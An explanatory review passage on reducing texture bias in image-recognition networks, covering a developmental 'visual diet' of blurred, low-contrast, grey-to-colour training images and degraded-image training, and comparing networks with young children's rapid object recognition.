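One small network did learn some shape when colour was available. Its neighbouring units competed, so fewer were active at once, as in Kayyam's modified network. After training on coloured rectangles, it classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly. It still relied more on texture than on shape for some pictures, and it learned the striped Ls and Ts slightly less well than the standard version (96.1% compared with 100%). Adding recurrent connections made little difference.

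These results may not apply fully to photographs. Telling a wide rectangle from a tall one requires the network to respond to overall shape, but not to how several parts fit together.

### Training images that mature like a child's sight

Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how these abilities develop from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training images. They call this a developmental visual diet.

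For each simulated age, a program blurs the image by an amount based on eyesight at that age. An image 100 pixels wide gets a blur of 4 pixels for 20/600 vision, but only about 0.13 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. The program also separates the image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and deletes those that are too weak. Finally, it mixes grey and colour versions of the image:

training image = (1 − s) × grey image + s × colour image

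Here, s is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. All later tests of the network use clear images.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs. With standard training, it had a texture bias of 66% and recognised 63.0% of ordinary photographs. One version of the visual diet lowered its texture bias to 30% and raised its accuracy to 65.0%. Another lowered the bias to 17% but reduced accuracy by 4.3 points. The most extreme version lowered the bias to 10%, about the same as in four-year-olds. Adults have a texture bias of about 4%.

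The researchers also trained eight other architectures, including AlexNet and two vision transformers, on a version of the diet, which substantially lowered texture bias in all of them. This is strong evidence that training affects texture bias across architectures.

However, the researchers had tried up to 48 combinations of settings and picked three partly for their results on the cue-conflict test. Those settings also worked with larger sets of training photographs, but the test pictures stayed the same, so the low texture bias may partly reflect tuning to this test.

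Of the diet's three changes, removing weak contrasts seems to have mattered most. On its own, it lowered texture bias to 27%, compared with 59% for blur alone and 15% for all three changes together. Only one network was trained for each combination, so small differences could be due to chance. The order also mattered, because networks that received the altered images in random order chose shape less often.

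### Does the visual diet help with new tasks?

The choice of test can hide or reveal an improvement. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compared 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. Some had learned to name the shape in pictures with conflicting cues. This group showed no significant shape preference on the usual cue-conflict pictures (p = 0.181), but did on a newer set (p = 0.018). Interventions therefore need several kinds of test.

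Lu and colleagues tested their networks on 6,874 scenes with hidden shapes, such as a guitar formed by the buildings of a city. ResNet-50 recognised 8.7% of the shapes after standard training and 36.2% after the most extreme visual diet. However, that diet also reduced its recognition of the scenes themselves from roughly 60% to about 20%. Training on repainted images, which is known to lower texture bias, helped less with the hidden shapes, with a score of only 14.3%.

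The network also beat GPT-4o, which scored 15.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 21.2%. This comparison is less convincing. Lu and colleagues say they told the vision-language models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods section is only a request for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Naming the scene would have been a reasonable answer to that prompt.

The result also doesn't prove that the network learned how parts fit together. Shrinking pictures helped vision-language models find the figures hidden in them, because it removed distracting detail. Training on images without fine detail could likewise have taught ResNet-50 to ignore that detail. Visual anagrams would be a better test.

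The benefits did extend to several kinds of damage absent from the visual diet. With severe noise or simulated bad weather, the network was about twice as accurate as one with standard training. It also coped better with adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. Under the strongest form of one attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Lu and colleagues didn't test objects in unusual poses or with broken outlines, so we don't know whether the diet would help with those.

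Other researchers have found benefits from similar training. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on videos of objects or videos from infants' head cameras. Early in training, the images changed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. These networks were better than ordinary ones at judging depth and recognising objects, including in unfamiliar kinds of image. *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks* (2025) used small pictures in which colour or image damage usually indicated the correct answer. Starting with grey, blurred pictures made no difference when that clue was reliable, but helped considerably when it was not.

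### Training on blur, noise and bad weather

In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with blur, noise, or a mixture of snow, fog and rain. They compared the networks with people who watched each picture gradually emerge from extreme blur or noise until they could recognise it. The pictures came from 16 categories, and 20 people took part in each condition.

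Training on blur carried over best, because it also helped the networks with noise. Training on noise helped a lot with noise but only modestly with blur, and training on bad weather helped much less. The researchers think the severity of the damage matters more than how natural it looks, because mild noise in training also gave weak results.

After any of these kinds of training, the networks also came closer to people in how much each picture could be degraded before it became unrecognisable. Networks trained on noise matched people best. But the study tested only blur and noise, so it can't show whether the networks became better at using the shape of a whole object.

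Wolff and colleagues blurred only the test pictures in the model-vs-human benchmark, which halved the remaining gap in how closely networks' answers resembled people's. They changed neither the architecture nor what the networks had learned, so part of that gap came from fine detail in the pictures.

Cutler and colleagues retrained ViT, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar views, but they tested the model only on objects it had trained on.

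### Do children learn from fewer examples?

Preschool children can recognise objects in brief, incomplete pictures after seeing far fewer different examples than many networks train on. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, which Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025, reports that children as young as three could do this when each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, with a mask before and after it. The computer models matched the children only if they had trained on more examples of objects than a child could see.

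In an earlier version of the study, *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) showed 128 children aged three to five outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds each, and the children chose between two answers. Some outlines were complete and others had distorted or missing contours. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did so at every speed with complete outlines, but less consistently with the others.

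The researchers trained classifiers on features that the networks had extracted from 5 to 300 ordinary photographs of each object, then tested them on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and used the best result, so a poor choice of classifier is less likely to have held the networks back. Even so, the networks rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds.

Training on repainted images helped, and recurrent networks generally did better than feed-forward ones, so both training and architecture seemed to matter here. However, Jarvers and Neumann found little or no benefit from recurrence, as did Maniquet and colleagues.

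Temple University, where Ayzenberg works, says the children outperformed the best computer vision models available, but also that models with more visual experience than a human could have did better than the children. This fits Ayzenberg's claim that human vision is "far more data efficient", meaning that people learn more from the same amount of experience.

The size of this advantage depends on what counts as experience. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 63 million seconds of vision, more than four times the 14 million images in the full version of ImageNet. But many of those seconds show the same bedroom, parents and toys, so the child has seen far fewer different objects. Networks also train on the same images repeatedly. Lu and colleagues' networks went through up to 1.5 million photographs 300 times, which makes up to 450 million presentations, or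 about seven for each second of the child's waking life.

Turning a toy may also help a child learn to recognise it, because the image changes quickly while the toy stays the same. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) describes a leading theory that the brain learns to recognise objects by looking for what stays the same over time. A network trained on unrelated photographs can't learn this way, because the photographs don't show the same object from one moment to the next.

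Networks can learn something from very limited experience when the images are related in this way. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) gave convolutional networks the same kind of visual experience as chicks raised with a single object, seen from a range of only 60 degrees. Networks trained with five methods, all without labels, scored between 68.5% and 82.6% at recognising objects across views, where chance was 50%. However, the task was much simpler than the one the children did, and the networks' answers came from a classifier trained on labelled views. A closer comparison with children would involve training a network only on video from a child's head camera, then testing it on the same brief outlines.
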